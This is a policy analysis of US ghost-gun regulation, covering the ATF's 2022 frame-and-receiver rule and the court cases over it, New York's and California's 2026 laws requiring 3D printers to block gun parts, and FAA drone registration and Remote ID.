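Kit makers and home gunsmiths sued before the rule took effect. They argued that the Gun Control Act gave ATF no authority over any kit or unfinished frame. A federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, agreed in 2023 and struck the rule down, and the appeals court largely upheld him. The Supreme Court let ATF enforce the rule while the case continued, and in March 2025 it ruled 7–2 for the government.

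Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote for the majority, began by calling "weapon" an artifact noun, a word for things people make for a purpose. He argued that speakers often use such words for unfinished things when the purpose is obvious. A writer may ask a friend to read her novel when she has only a draft, and someone who brings home a flat pack from IKEA says he has bought a table. Gorsuch thought an ordinary person would likewise call the Polymer80 kit a weapon.

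His second argument came from the Act's text and is harder to answer. Congress wrote that "weapon" includes a starter gun, the blank-firing pistol that officials use at races. A starter gun can't fire bullets until somebody alters it, which an untrained person can do in under an hour with a power tool from a hardware shop. If that makes a starter gun readily convertible, then a Polymer80 kit is too, since it can be made into a working gun in 21 minutes.

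Subsection (B) was harder for the government because the words "readily be converted" appear only in subsection (A). Gorsuch wrote that "frame" and "receiver" are artifact nouns too. He added that the Act elsewhere requires a serial number on the frame or receiver of items, such as silencers, that have no finished frame or receiver, and that ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades. The challengers' lawyer nearly conceded the point by saying he had no "quarrel" with that earlier practice.

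Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress knew how to cover things that can be converted, and that its decision to do so for weapons but not for frames was decisive. He also denied that a box of parts without a working frame is a weapon. If the Act was unclear, he would have applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The challengers had also warned that the majority's reasoning could make ordinary AR-15 rifle receivers count as machine-gun receivers under a different law, because owners can convert them. The majority relied on the government's assurance that these receivers do not qualify.

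Justice Samuel Alito dissented separately over the test the majority used. The challengers had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole rather than its application to a particular product. The majority held that such a challenge fails if the rule is lawful for at least some products. Alito objected that this standard is very demanding and suggested that the Court first ask both sides for further argument on it. Gorsuch answered that the challengers had never disputed the standard.

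Although seven justices supported it, the ruling is narrow because of that standard. It establishes that ATF may regulate kits like Polymer80's, but not where the agency's authority ends. Gorsuch compared finding that limit to deciding when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed, and he left the harder cases for later. The Court also did not consider whether the rule was constitutional.

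### The rule in late 2026

The constitutional question came back to Judge O'Connor, who ruled against the government on 17 August 2026. The plaintiffs were the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and Defense Distributed, a company that sells unfinished frames and publishes files for printing guns. O'Connor held that the definitions for kits and for unfinished frames were both too vague to enforce and violated the right to bear arms.

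On vagueness, he found that the eight factors have no weights and no threshold, so a seller has to rely on "guesswork and intuition", as Josh C reports in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. This is a real difficulty, and sellers helped create it. When ATF judged products mainly by how complete they were, companies designed products just incomplete enough to avoid regulation. A flexible test prevents that, but an honest seller can't be sure in advance whether the rule covers a product.

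The Second Amendment holding is more serious for the government, because a clearer definition would not fix it. Under Supreme Court precedent, the government must show that a gun restriction fits the country's historical tradition. Its lawyers cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, while the 2022 rule is meant to help police trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). He also found that making guns at home was common in early America. Everytown Law, a gun-control group, responded that nobody has a constitutional right to buy an untraceable kit without a background check and said it expected the government to appeal, according to The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed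 over gun 'frame or receiver' rules* (2026).

O'Connor's order stops ATF from enforcing the two definitions against Defense Distributed and the foundation's members, and only for four of the company's products. It does not strike down the rule nationwide, but it covers future members of the foundation, so a customer may be able to gain protection by joining.

A second court ruled similarly in September, when a federal judge held that Delaware's ban on unfinished frames violated the Second Amendment. Delaware has asked her to reconsider, arguing that a serial number is at most an incidental burden on gun owners, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed ‘Ghost Gun’*. In August, an appeals court ordered the dismissal of a lawsuit by California and a gun-control group seeking stricter federal rules, because the plaintiffs lacked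 standing.

The Trump administration has gone back and forth on the rule. President Trump ordered a review of gun regulations in February 2025. The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule* reports that in April 2026 a Justice Department lawyer wrote in an email, made public by the gun-rights group Gun Owners of America, that the government would keep the definition of frame and receiver "at this time". Later that month ATF published 34 changes to its regulations and left this rule out. By then, Crump reports, government lawyers were telling their opponents that a new version was still coming.

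ATF's director, Robert Cekada, said in November that he would repeal all the Biden-era rules, and that changing a rule takes "almost two years" (Williams, in *ATF Director*, a newsletter that a gun-rights group supports). The agency's chief counsel, who had led the rewriting of its gun rules, had resigned at the end of October (CBS News, *ATF's top lawyer, who oversaw overhaul of its firearms regulations, resigns*). The 2022 rule was therefore still unchanged in late 2026 and still bound most sellers, but neither the courts nor the administration could be relied on to keep it.

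### Did the rule reduce ghost guns?

Police sent about 1,600 ghost guns to ATF for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF reported about 25,800 for 2022 and 27,500 for 2023. The count kept rising after the rule took effect, but growth slowed from 34 percent in 2022 to about 7 percent in 2023. State and city figures suggest that the growth stopped. California's attorney general has put recoveries in the state at an average of more than 11,000 a year since 2021, up from 26 in 2015, and police in several large cities, including Baltimore, have reported declines since their peak.

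If the rule worked, we would expect a delay, because guns often reach the police years after their first sale and the rule did not recall the kits people already owned.

The kit business shrank. Polymer80 closed in 2024, after Washington, Los Angeles and Baltimore had won judgments or settlements totaling about $10 million. Those cities sued mostly under local consumer-protection and nuisance law, so the federal rule was not the only cause. But the rule removed much of the kits' appeal, because buyers could no longer use them to avoid serial numbers and background checks.

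No published study seems to separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed at the time. More than a dozen states passed their own ghost-gun laws. Violence was also falling for other reasons. Murders fell by about 12 percent in 2023 and 15 percent in 2024, according to the FBI, and fewer shootings mean fewer recovered guns of every kind. A useful study would track ghost guns as a share of all recovered guns, and compare states that already had strict laws with states where the federal rule was the first restriction. If the rule mattered, the share should have fallen more in the second group.

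Even good recovery counts would be hard to interpret. Part of the rise before 2022 reflects better reporting, because many police departments saw no point in submitting a gun without a serial number before ATF encouraged them to. A recovered gun also may not have been fired. ATF linked 692 of the roughly 45,000 suspected home-made guns recovered from 2016 to 2021, or about 1.5 percent, to investigations of homicide or attempted homicide. Police may have found the others in a car or during a drug search.

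The rule also changes what counts as a ghost gun. A pistol built from a kit with a serial number no longer counts as one, so the total can fall while the same people commit the same crimes with nearly the same weapon. The counts can't show what a buyer would have done without a kit. Someone who steals a factory pistol instead isn't in the ghost-gun figures but is just as dangerous, though the police can trace the gun to its owner. Ghost guns made up less than 5 percent of the guns police sent for tracing in 2023, so people who wanted a gun for crime had plenty of other sources.

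### Printed frames and regulated barrels

The 2022 rule depends on a company selling the unfinished frame. A person with a 3D printer can make the frame from a file and a spool of plastic, and then no seller has to check or record anything. According to TechSpot, ATF's position is that people may print guns for their own use, generally without a serial number, as long as metal detectors can find them. A person legally barred from having guns commits a crime by printing one, but no seller checks him first.

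Everytown collected figures from about 20 cities, where police recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Police recovered far more kit guns, and they have become better at recognising printed parts, which may explain part of the increase. But the increase came while the kit trade was shrinking, so some buyers may have switched to printed guns.

American law regulates the frame of a modern pistol, which is the easiest part to print. The frame can be plastic because it doesn't have to contain the explosion. The barrel and slide take most of the force and usually have to be metal, but in most states anyone can order them by post without a background check. One response is to pass laws that require 3D printers to block gun parts. Another is to regulate the metal parts. Starting in July 2027, a law California passed in 2025 will require barrel buyers to go to a licensed dealer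 in person and pass a background check.

Germany has long regulated these parts. Its Weapons Act treats the barrel, the chamber and the bolt or breech as equivalent to a complete gun, so a buyer needs a permit for each. Government proof houses also test the parts that bear pressure by firing overloaded cartridges. European Union law now requires a mark on every essential component, including the barrel, slide, cylinder, bolt and frame. Someone who prints a frame in Germany still cannot lawfully get the rest of the pistol without a permit. This approach requires a much larger system of permits and records, which has to cover spare parts as well as guns.

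A designer in Germany created the FGC-9, a partly printed gun whose files appeared online in 2020, so that Europeans could build a gun without buying any regulated part. Builders make the barrel themselves, which takes more skill and time than finishing a Polymer80 frame, and the gun may be less reliable. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in the German city of Halle with home-made guns, which jammed repeatedly. He killed two people nearby. One attack isn't enough evidence that the controls on barrels saved lives, and home-built designs have improved since then.

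## Can gun files and 3D printers themselves be controlled?

Printing a gun at home requires a file that describes the parts and a machine to make them. The US government began trying to restrict gun files in 2013, and several states later passed their own laws on sharing them. These measures stopped some publishers from offering the files openly, but copies stayed online. In 2026 New York and California became the first states to pass laws under which printers would have to detect gun parts and block their printing. Neither law requires anyone to change a printer yet, and both depend on technical findings that may never be made.

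### The Liberator and the export rules

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, fired a plastic pistol called the Liberator, and his organisation, Defense Distributed, posted the files online for free. According to *Printing Insecurity* (Walther, 2014), a printer could make 15 of its 16 parts, and the other was a nail from a hardware shop. The pistol was a poor weapon. Austrian government experts had to change the barrel after every shot, and copies that American officials printed in one type of plastic exploded.

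Five days after the files went up, the State Department told Wilson to take them down while it decided whether he needed an export licence. It reasoned that posting technical data on an open website counts as exporting it, since foreigners can download it. Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites such as the Pirate Bay. Walther concluded that existing weapons laws covered printed guns, but that it was "practically impossible" to remove the files from circulation.

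Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government was restraining speech in advance, as Bernstein had argued about encryption code. In 2016 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit refused, two to one, to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The majority reasoned that if Wilson published the files and later lost, nobody could recall them. It didn't decide the free-speech question.

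In June 2018 the government settled, agreeing to let the files go online and to pay almost $40,000 of the plaintiffs' legal costs. Defense Distributed posted them on 27 July. A group of states led by Washington sued, and on 31 July Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the government from allowing the files online. Wilson took them down again, but within a month he was selling copies by post to American customers, which export law did not prevent.

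In January 2020 the two departments issued rules that moved most non-military guns, along with their files, from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Lasnik held up the transfer of the files until 2021, when the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such changes. The Commerce Department now requires a licence to post ready-to-print files online. This restricts American companies that publish under their own names, but it does not cover files that one American gives another inside the country, and it has little effect on foreign designers such as the German behind the FGC-9.

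### State laws on sharing files

State laws can cover the domestic transfers that export law does not. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to people without a gun-making licence, and in 2026 it banned unlicensed people from possessing the files. California lets officials and others sue anyone who knowingly distributes the files to an unlicensed person, with some exceptions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

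New York made distributing gun files a misdemeanour in 2026 unless the recipient has both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence. *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10*, as published by Public.Law, exempts senders who reasonably believe that the recipient won't use the file to make an illegal weapon or pass it on unlawfully. A separate offence covers possessing a file with the intent to do either. This use-based rule may be more practical, because police who find a printer and half-finished gun parts will often have evidence of intent.

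The free-speech objection has weakened in at least one part of the country. In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey against Defense Distributed, holding that the First Amendment does not protect purely functional code, according to News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. Enforcement is a bigger problem. A state can sue an identifiable company with assets, but people also share gun files anonymously and through encrypted services whose operators can't read them.

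### New York's printer law

New York's governor signed the printer law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, which had passed the Senate 39–22 and the Assembly 93–47 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). The law bans the sale or delivery of any 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". This must prevent the printer from starting any job, even a replacement cooker knob, until an algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a firearm or an illegal part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and the converters that turn a pistol into a machine gun.

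The law also covers machines that cut a shape out of solid material, such as computer-controlled milling machines. The timetable comes from the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) and its companion section on sales:

1. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, state agencies and the state university must convene a working group of experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, gun regulation and other fields.
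2. The group has up to a year to recommend minimum standards, including safeguards against circumvention.
3. The state's criminal justice agency then has nine months to issue rules.
4. The ban on sales begins one year after that.

If everyone takes the full time allowed, the ban will start around mid-2029. But if the working group of experts finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, the agency doesn't have to issue any rules until the group changes its mind, so the group can delay the ban for as long as it holds that view.

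The agency may also build a library of gun files, including scans of guns police have seized, and give printer makers and software developers access to it. An effective blocker needs such a collection, but a leak would spread the files the state is trying to restrict. The law requires the agency to prevent unauthorised access and forbids users from publishing the contents.

The enforcement provisions are weaker than they first appear. The attorney general can seek a court order against a seller, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue, but the penalty of $5,000 per product applies only to a "gun industry member" (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026). New York created that category for companies that make and sell guns, and it isn't clear that it includes ordinary printer makers.

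### California's AB 2047

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September 2026. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, originally proposed fixed deadlines. The June 2026 version required the state's Department of Justice to publish standards by September 2028 and manufacturers to certify every model they sold, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It also criminalized disabling a blocker in order to make guns.

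Legislators removed all of this over the summer. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the department to check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. ASTM is a private body that writes technical standards for industry. If it publishes a standard that demonstrates blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own requirements. The ban on selling printers without blockers begins a year later. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

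ASTM had not written a standard when *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reported the signing. If the standard appears just before the 2029 deadline, the sales ban could start as late as mid-2032. The final text of the law sets no penalty of its own and does not make it an offence to disable a blocker, although using a printer to make a gun without a state licence is already illegal in California.

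Other states that legislated in 2026 mostly regulated people who make or possess guns. Washington and Colorado banned using 3D printers to make certain firearms and conversion devices, Maine required serial numbers on home-made guns, and Virginia banned possessing guns without them. A Minnesota bill failed.

The New York and California laws are better evidence than the 2022 federal rule on gun kits that control moves away from producers as a technology spreads. They place a duty on companies that make a general-purpose machine, most of which have nothing to do with guns, and Bauer-Kahan cited evolving technology as a reason to act. But both states added this duty to their existing rules for gun makers and dealers, which remain in place.

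### How a printer would recognise a gun part

3D printing usually starts with a file that describes the surface of an object. A program called a slicer converts that file into a list of movements for a particular printer. Software that blocks gun printing can check the file in the slicer, but this works only if the printer accepts jobs from no other program. It can also check the list of movements inside the printer, which is harder because the same object produces different movements on different printers and with different settings.

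The software can compare the file with a library of known gun designs. An exact comparison almost never blocks a harmless object, but it misses modified copies and any design that isn't in the library. A looser comparison of shapes and proportions can recognise modified copies, but it blocks more harmless objects and still depends on someone adding new designs to the library.

Alternatively, a developer can train software on many examples of gun parts and other objects, then use it to classify new files. This may catch new designs, but the software checks only an object's shape, which isn't always enough to tell what the object is for. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* lists tubes, brackets and levers among the ordinary objects that the software might confuse with gun parts. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making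 guns* (Lieb, 2026) includes an interview with Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), who gave the example of an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a part for converting a rifle to automatic fire.

Because gun parts are a tiny share of what people print, software that blocks them could stop mostly harmless jobs even with a low error rate. Suppose that 100 of every million print jobs are gun parts, and that the software catches 95 of them but wrongly stops 1 percent of everything else. It would stop about 10,000 harmless jobs, and fewer than one in a hundred blocked jobs would be a gun part. If it wrongly stopped only 0.01 percent, about half of the blocked jobs would be gun parts. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer resemblance to gun parts before the software blocks a job, but it will then miss more of them.

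Specialists disagree about how close the technology is to being usable. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that sells software for searching 3D shapes, told Lieb that geometric search is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". Stevenson (2026) writes in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that reliable detection is impossible because gun parts and other parts often have identical shapes. Both are probably right about some parts. The frame of a popular pistol is distinctive, and a blocker that only had to recognise unaltered copies of widely shared files might do well, but a short tube could be part of many things besides a gun. The June version of California's bill would have required standards for acceptable rates of misses and false alarms, which would have forced developers to measure them, but the final version doesn't mention error rates.

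### Why banknotes are easier

The best-known precedent is the colour photocopier that will not copy money. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed in 2002 and named the EURion constellation. Copiers check for the pattern and stop if they find it. A group of central banks also supplies detection software to makers of scanners, printers and image editors, who use it voluntarily. Adobe added it to Photoshop in 2003.

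This precedent shows that manufacturers can make ordinary office equipment block the copying of banknotes without much inconvenience to customers. But central banks design both the banknotes and the marks on them, and only a few hundred designs are current. Nobody can make all gun designers put a mark in their files. Also, hardly anyone legitimately needs a perfect copy of a banknote, while many people need to print tubes and brackets.

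Banknote detection is also hard to evade because a counterfeiter can't change a note's appearance much without shopkeepers rejecting it. This constraint is mostly absent for guns, since a gun part can change shape considerably and still work.

Determined users have also gotten around banknote blocking, even though banknotes have fixed designs and carry marks that a blocker can detect. The US Secret Service said that ink-jet and laser printers produced nearly 60 percent of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 2013, compared with less than 1 percent in 1995. The figure doesn't measure how many casual attempts the safeguards prevented.

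Printer makers have also identified users instead of refusing jobs. Many colour laser printers put tiny yellow dots on each page that encode the printer's serial number. A plastic gun may carry similar evidence by accident. News From The States describes Australian research that found distinct chemical signatures in some printing plastics, so investigators might be able to connect a gun to the plastic supply it came from. This would help police after a crime without requiring software to inspect everyone's designs.

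### Supporters and opponents

Everytown, which sponsored AB 2047, argues that printers let children and people with felony convictions avoid background checks. As one example, it reports that the bedroom of an 18-year-old in San Jose contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan District Attorney, said in ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) that blocking could be a "complete game changer".

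Bauer-Kahan's example of a police seizure in Santa Rosa is weaker than some of the others. Police seized three printers and 167 guns, 150 of which had obliterated serial numbers. Those 150 must once have had serial numbers, so most of them probably came from factories, and a blocker on the printers would not have stopped anyone from making them.

Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, says his group supports both states' legislation but "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter the designs or print somewhere else. Supporters can answer that many people won't make the effort. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, notes that laws have changed behaviour before by removing the easiest option. This argument is good for a curious teenager who downloads a popular file but poor for a dealer who prints guns for sale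 and can spend a week bypassing the block, so Bragg's "game changer" seems too strong.

EFF objects mainly to the inspection of everybody's files. If the check runs on a company's servers, the company could see private designs and trade secrets. A blocker that runs entirely inside the printer would address this objection, but it would need regular updates and more computing power than cheap printers may have. Neither state's law requires this design or limits what a manufacturer may record. Neither provides an appeal when a printer refuses a harmless job. Before New York passed its law, EFF (2026) also warned that established manufacturers could use the rules to lock customers into their own software and exclude competitors. It added that governments could later extend the system to lawful speech.

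Parts of the industry object to the principle of regulating printers. David Tobin, a consultant who campaigned against AB 2047, says in *Why California's 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry* (Listek, 2026) that the bill "regulates a tool, not the crime". The reply is that the crime is very hard to detect, because no seller is involved and police may learn of a printed gun only after a shooting. The National Rifle Association also objects that the laws restrict only people who obey them. A Second Amendment challenge is likely if either sales ban takes effect.

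### Printers the laws don't reach

Decker estimates that the world had more than 3 million 3D printers by 2026. Owners in New York and California may keep using the printers they already have without a blocker, but selling them could become illegal. California's final law bans any sale of a printer without a blocker once the requirement begins, unless the department adds an exception. The June version had exempted private sales of older printers. New York's ban has no exception for second-hand printers. Neither state has an obvious way to police a sale between neighbours, and an old printer can keep working for years.

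Hobbyists have also built their own printers since the 2000s, using motors, metal rails, circuit boards and free published software. In 2013 a team at Michigan Technological University used less than $1,500 of parts to build one that printed in metal, as Walther describes. Both states regulate printer sales but not building a printer at home, and neither law specifies how complete a kit must be to count as a printer. Regulators spent decades on the same question about unfinished gun frames.

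California could regulate printer kits, but it could hardly restrict the motors and circuit boards, which are used in many other products. Blocking may therefore work better on machines that few people could build themselves, such as DNA synthesizers programmed to reject dangerous orders.

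## Do registration and Remote ID make drone operators answerable?

A drone's operator can stand half a mile away behind a building, so a police officer who sees the drone often cannot tell who is flying it. American rules try to make operators identifiable. Since 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, has required most owners to register. Since September 2023 it has also required most drones to use Remote ID, a system that broadcasts an identifier and the drone's position during flight.

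Remote ID can help police find out whose drone is in the air, which the first register could not do. But many owners don't seem to comply, local police went years without a quick way to look up an owner's name, and an attacker can fly a drone that doesn't broadcast.

### A register that a court struck down and Congress restored

From 2007 the FAA claimed authority over commercial drones but left hobbyists to voluntary standards, according to the law firm Benesch. Businesses had to apply individually for permission to fly. The agency had granted more than 5,000 exemptions by August 2016, when a general rule for commercial flights replaced most of them. It could hardly have reviewed hobbyists one by one, because they were buying hundreds of thousands of drones.

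The FAA chose registration for them. Its rule took effect on 21 December 2015, just before a Christmas when officials expected very large drone sales. Owners had to pay $5 and put a registration number on the aircraft, and those who didn't register risked up to three years in prison (Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*). The rule covered drones weighing between 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and 55 pounds.

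But in 2012 Congress had forbidden the FAA to make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, sued. The FAA replied that it was only applying an old duty to register aircraft, and that the rule improved safety. In May 2017 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for Taylor in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*. The judges found that the new requirements, fees and penalties amounted to a new rule, whatever its purpose. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in the court's opinion that Congress was "always free to repeal or amend" the ban, Lawfare reports.

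Congress restored registration in December 2017 and repealed the ban the following year. It could do this easily because *Taylor v. Huerta* rested on a statute. The 2026 ruling against the ghost gun rule rests partly on the Second Amendment, which Congress can't amend by passing a law.

The FAA's register reached one million drones in January 2018, of which hobbyists had registered 878,000 (Flight Safety Foundation). In November 2025 the total was 837,513, including 453,635 commercial registrations and 371,334 recreational ones (FAA, *Drones by the Numbers*, 2025). This doesn't necessarily mean that Americans own fewer drones. Owners must renew every three years, and in February 2021 the recreational count fell by 60 percent and the commercial count by 27 percent, according to a post reproduced by the trade outlet DroneXL (2021). A hobbyist also registers once for any number of drones, while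 a business registers each one.

Some hobbyists certainly don't register, but nobody knows how many. More than 1.2 million people have passed the FAA's safety test for recreational flyers, over three times the number of recreational registrations. That gap overstates how many people fail to register, because the test certificate never expires and even people whose drones are too light to require registration must take the test.

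Recreational drones of 250 grams or less are exempt from registration, and manufacturers design for that limit. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, sells a popular series that weighs 249 grams. The sellers of "80 percent" receivers also designed products to stay just outside a legal definition, but designing drones this way may improve safety, since a lighter drone does less damage when it hits something.

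### How Remote ID works

The FAA published the Remote ID rule in January 2021. Manufacturers had to build Remote ID into new drones from September 2022, and operators had to comply a year later. The FAA delayed penalties until March 2024 because add-on transmitters were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for exempt flying areas.

The system works as follows:

1. At take-off the drone starts sending a message over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and it repeats the message at least once a second until it shuts down.
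2. Each message gives an identifier (normally a serial number), the time, the drone's position, altitude and speed, and the position of either the operator or the take-off point.
3. Anyone in range with a suitable phone or receiver can read the message, which does not contain a name.
4. An officer who wants a name asks the FAA, which looks for the serial number in its register.

Operators can comply in three ways:

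| | Built-in unit | Add-on module | Designated flying area |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it broadcasts about the person | Operator's current position | Take-off point | Nothing |
| Emergency status | Yes | No | No |
| Main restriction | None beyond the ordinary flight rules | Operator must keep the drone in sight | Drone and operator must both stay inside the area |

Only recognised hobby organisations and educational institutions can ask the FAA to designate a flying area. Remote ID modules let people keep using older and home-built drones, but an owner can move one module between several aircraft, so the signal identifies the owner more reliably than the drone.

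The FAA calls Remote ID a "digital license plate", but unlike a car's plate, a built-in unit broadcasts the operator's location, so an officer can walk to the operator without consulting the register. The walk is often short. In ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study by a group of universities, about half of the recorded flights stayed within roughly 600 feet of the operator. An angry neighbour can find the operator in the same way, which is one reason many pilots dislike the rule.

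The Remote ID signal doesn't travel far. A company that makes receivers told ASSURE that they pick it up from about 3 nautical miles away in towns and 7 in the countryside. The United States has no national network of receivers, so if no receiver nearby picks up the signal, investigators can't recover it later.

European registers cover more light drones. The European Union requires operators to register if their drone weighs at least 250 grams, or if it is lighter but has a camera and isn't a toy. Since January 2024, most new drones above 250 grams have had to broadcast a signal that includes the operator's registration number and the drone's serial number. Britain now requires registration for camera drones that weigh at least 100 grams. It introduced Remote ID for most new drones in January 2026 and plans to extend it in 2028 to older and home-built camera drones of at least 100 grams.

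### Brennan v. Dickson

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot who owns the retailer RaceDayQuads, argued that Remote ID was constant warrantless surveillance that violated the Fourth Amendment. The D.C. Circuit (2022) unanimously rejected his claim that July. Like the challengers to the ghost gun rule, Brennan had attacked the whole rule rather than a particular use of it. The judges held that his challenge had to fail because people almost always fly drones in public. They found it hard to see "what could be private about flying a drone in the open air" (quoted in Mondaq).

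The court also relied on the rule's limits. The rule doesn't make pilots' personal details public, and officials may connect a signal to those details only within constitutional and other legal limits. It also doesn't provide for storing the signals for later searches. *Brennan* therefore didn't settle whether a police force could lawfully record every flight in a city for a year.

Large-scale recording of Remote ID messages is already possible. ASSURE's sensors collected millions of them in about a year, and the researchers used them to map where flights began. In Indianapolis, the most common starting point was low-density housing. The researchers didn't have operators' names, but a launch point in someone's back garden may be enough to identify that person.

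The FAA's 2019 draft rule would have made such recording routine by requiring drones to send their data over the internet to a service provider as well as broadcast it locally. The agency dropped the internet requirement after many objections, saying it had not anticipated the technical difficulties. Dropping it made the rule easier to defend in *Brennan* but less useful to the police, who can see only the drones near a receiver.

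The internet version of Remote ID may return for some flights. The FAA is preparing a rule on drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, and said in May 2026 that it would provide a way to share drones' live positions.

### How many drones broadcast

In April 2025 about 50 percent of commercial registrations and 31 percent of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to FAA figures in ASSURE's study. Some of the other owners were within the law because they fly only in designated areas or no longer fly, and the researchers think more drones broadcast than the register shows. But if an owner has never entered the drone's serial number in the register, police who receive the signal can't get a name from it.

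Rupprecht Law, a drone lawyer's site, found that 62 percent of registered aircraft from DJI and three other makers appeared not to comply with Remote ID, and that add-on modules had made almost no difference. The count covers only about 7,500 aircraft, far too few to include DJI's consumer models, so it may consist mostly of large farm drones.

Some manufacturers were late too. SkySafe, which sells drone detection equipment, examined products from seven brands shortly before the FAA began enforcing the rule. SkySafe found Skydio's drones fully ready and DJI's nearly so, but rated three brands non-compliant and saw serious faults in another, according to ASDNews (2024). SkySafe benefits when customers think Remote ID alone is unreliable, and these results are more than two years old.

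Sensor studies can't measure what share of drone operators comply with Remote ID, because the sensors detect only drones that broadcast it. They do show how operators fly while broadcasting. In ASSURE's sample, about 22 percent of flights went above 400 feet, the usual legal ceiling. Some of these flights were probably legal, since commercial operators may fly higher near tall structures.

A follow-up study found that 58 percent of flights in mapped areas around airports went above the altitude marked on the FAA's map (DroneXL (2026)). Operators can get individual permission to exceed that altitude, so some of these flights may have been legal. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, the researchers' own summary, adds that most activity was low, slow and close to the operator, which generally limits the risk. But many operators seem either not to know the limits or not to expect anyone to act on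 the Remote ID signal.

### Who looks up the name

In the system's first years, drone operators could reasonably expect no consequences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drones* (2024) that tribal, state and local police knew little about Remote ID. The FAA had given them guidance on starting their own drone programmes but none on using Remote ID in an investigation.

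An officer who did pick up a drone's serial number had to send it to one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also assisted with drug-smuggling cases. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, but most drone flights last less than 35 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said this arrangement would significantly delay their response. One large city police department had expected to search the register itself once the rule applied to operators, but found that it couldn't.

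In late 2024, when people across the northeastern United States reported mysterious drones at night, local police still could not search the FAA's database, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*.

Access has improved since. By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface that lets authorised users retrieve a drone's registration and flight permissions. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to use it, but the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, opted out. In March 2026 FAA staff showed police at a conference an application that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendation on police guidance, although one conference demonstration is weak evidence that officers around the country use the tool. Homeland Security had expected to finish its own application for police by August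 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on that application as open.

Penalties have been rare compared with the number of drones. In 2024 the FAA announced proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people, for flights over about 20 months. Prosecutors bring the most serious cases. In January 2025 a drone hit an aircraft fighting a wildfire in Los Angeles and damaged it badly enough to ground it for a time. The FBI recovered the drone's wreckage (AOPA, a pilots' association). The operator, who had flown the drone more than a mile and lost sight of it, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and agreed to pay at least $65,000. An ordinary illegal flight would not leave investigators with such physical evidence.

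ASSURE's study describes a drone flight in Terre Haute, Indiana, that began near a fast-food restaurant, crossed a federal prison and continued over the county jail. A sensor recorded the whole route. An officer with a receiver could have driven to the restaurant while the drone was in the air, but the researchers only found the flight in their data afterwards, and they could not check whether the operator had permission.

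### DJI removes its no-fly zones

DJI made more than 96 percent of the drones detected in the follow-up study, DroneXL reports, although the sensors picked up only drones that broadcast. For years this dominance gave DJI's software a great deal of influence over where Americans flew drones. The software used geofencing, which American law did not require. It compared a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted zones and kept the drone out of the most sensitive ones unless the operator had an unlocking code. The zones included airports, power plants and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*.

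On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced the no-fly zones in its American apps with "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on FAA data (DJI, 2025). The apps warn operators but let them fly in. DJI had made similar changes in Europe in 2024. Its policy chief, Adam Welsh, said that Remote ID gave the authorities "the tools needed to enforce existing rules" (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas*). AOPA notes that the announcement came ten days after the Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI drones, though DJI denied any political motive.

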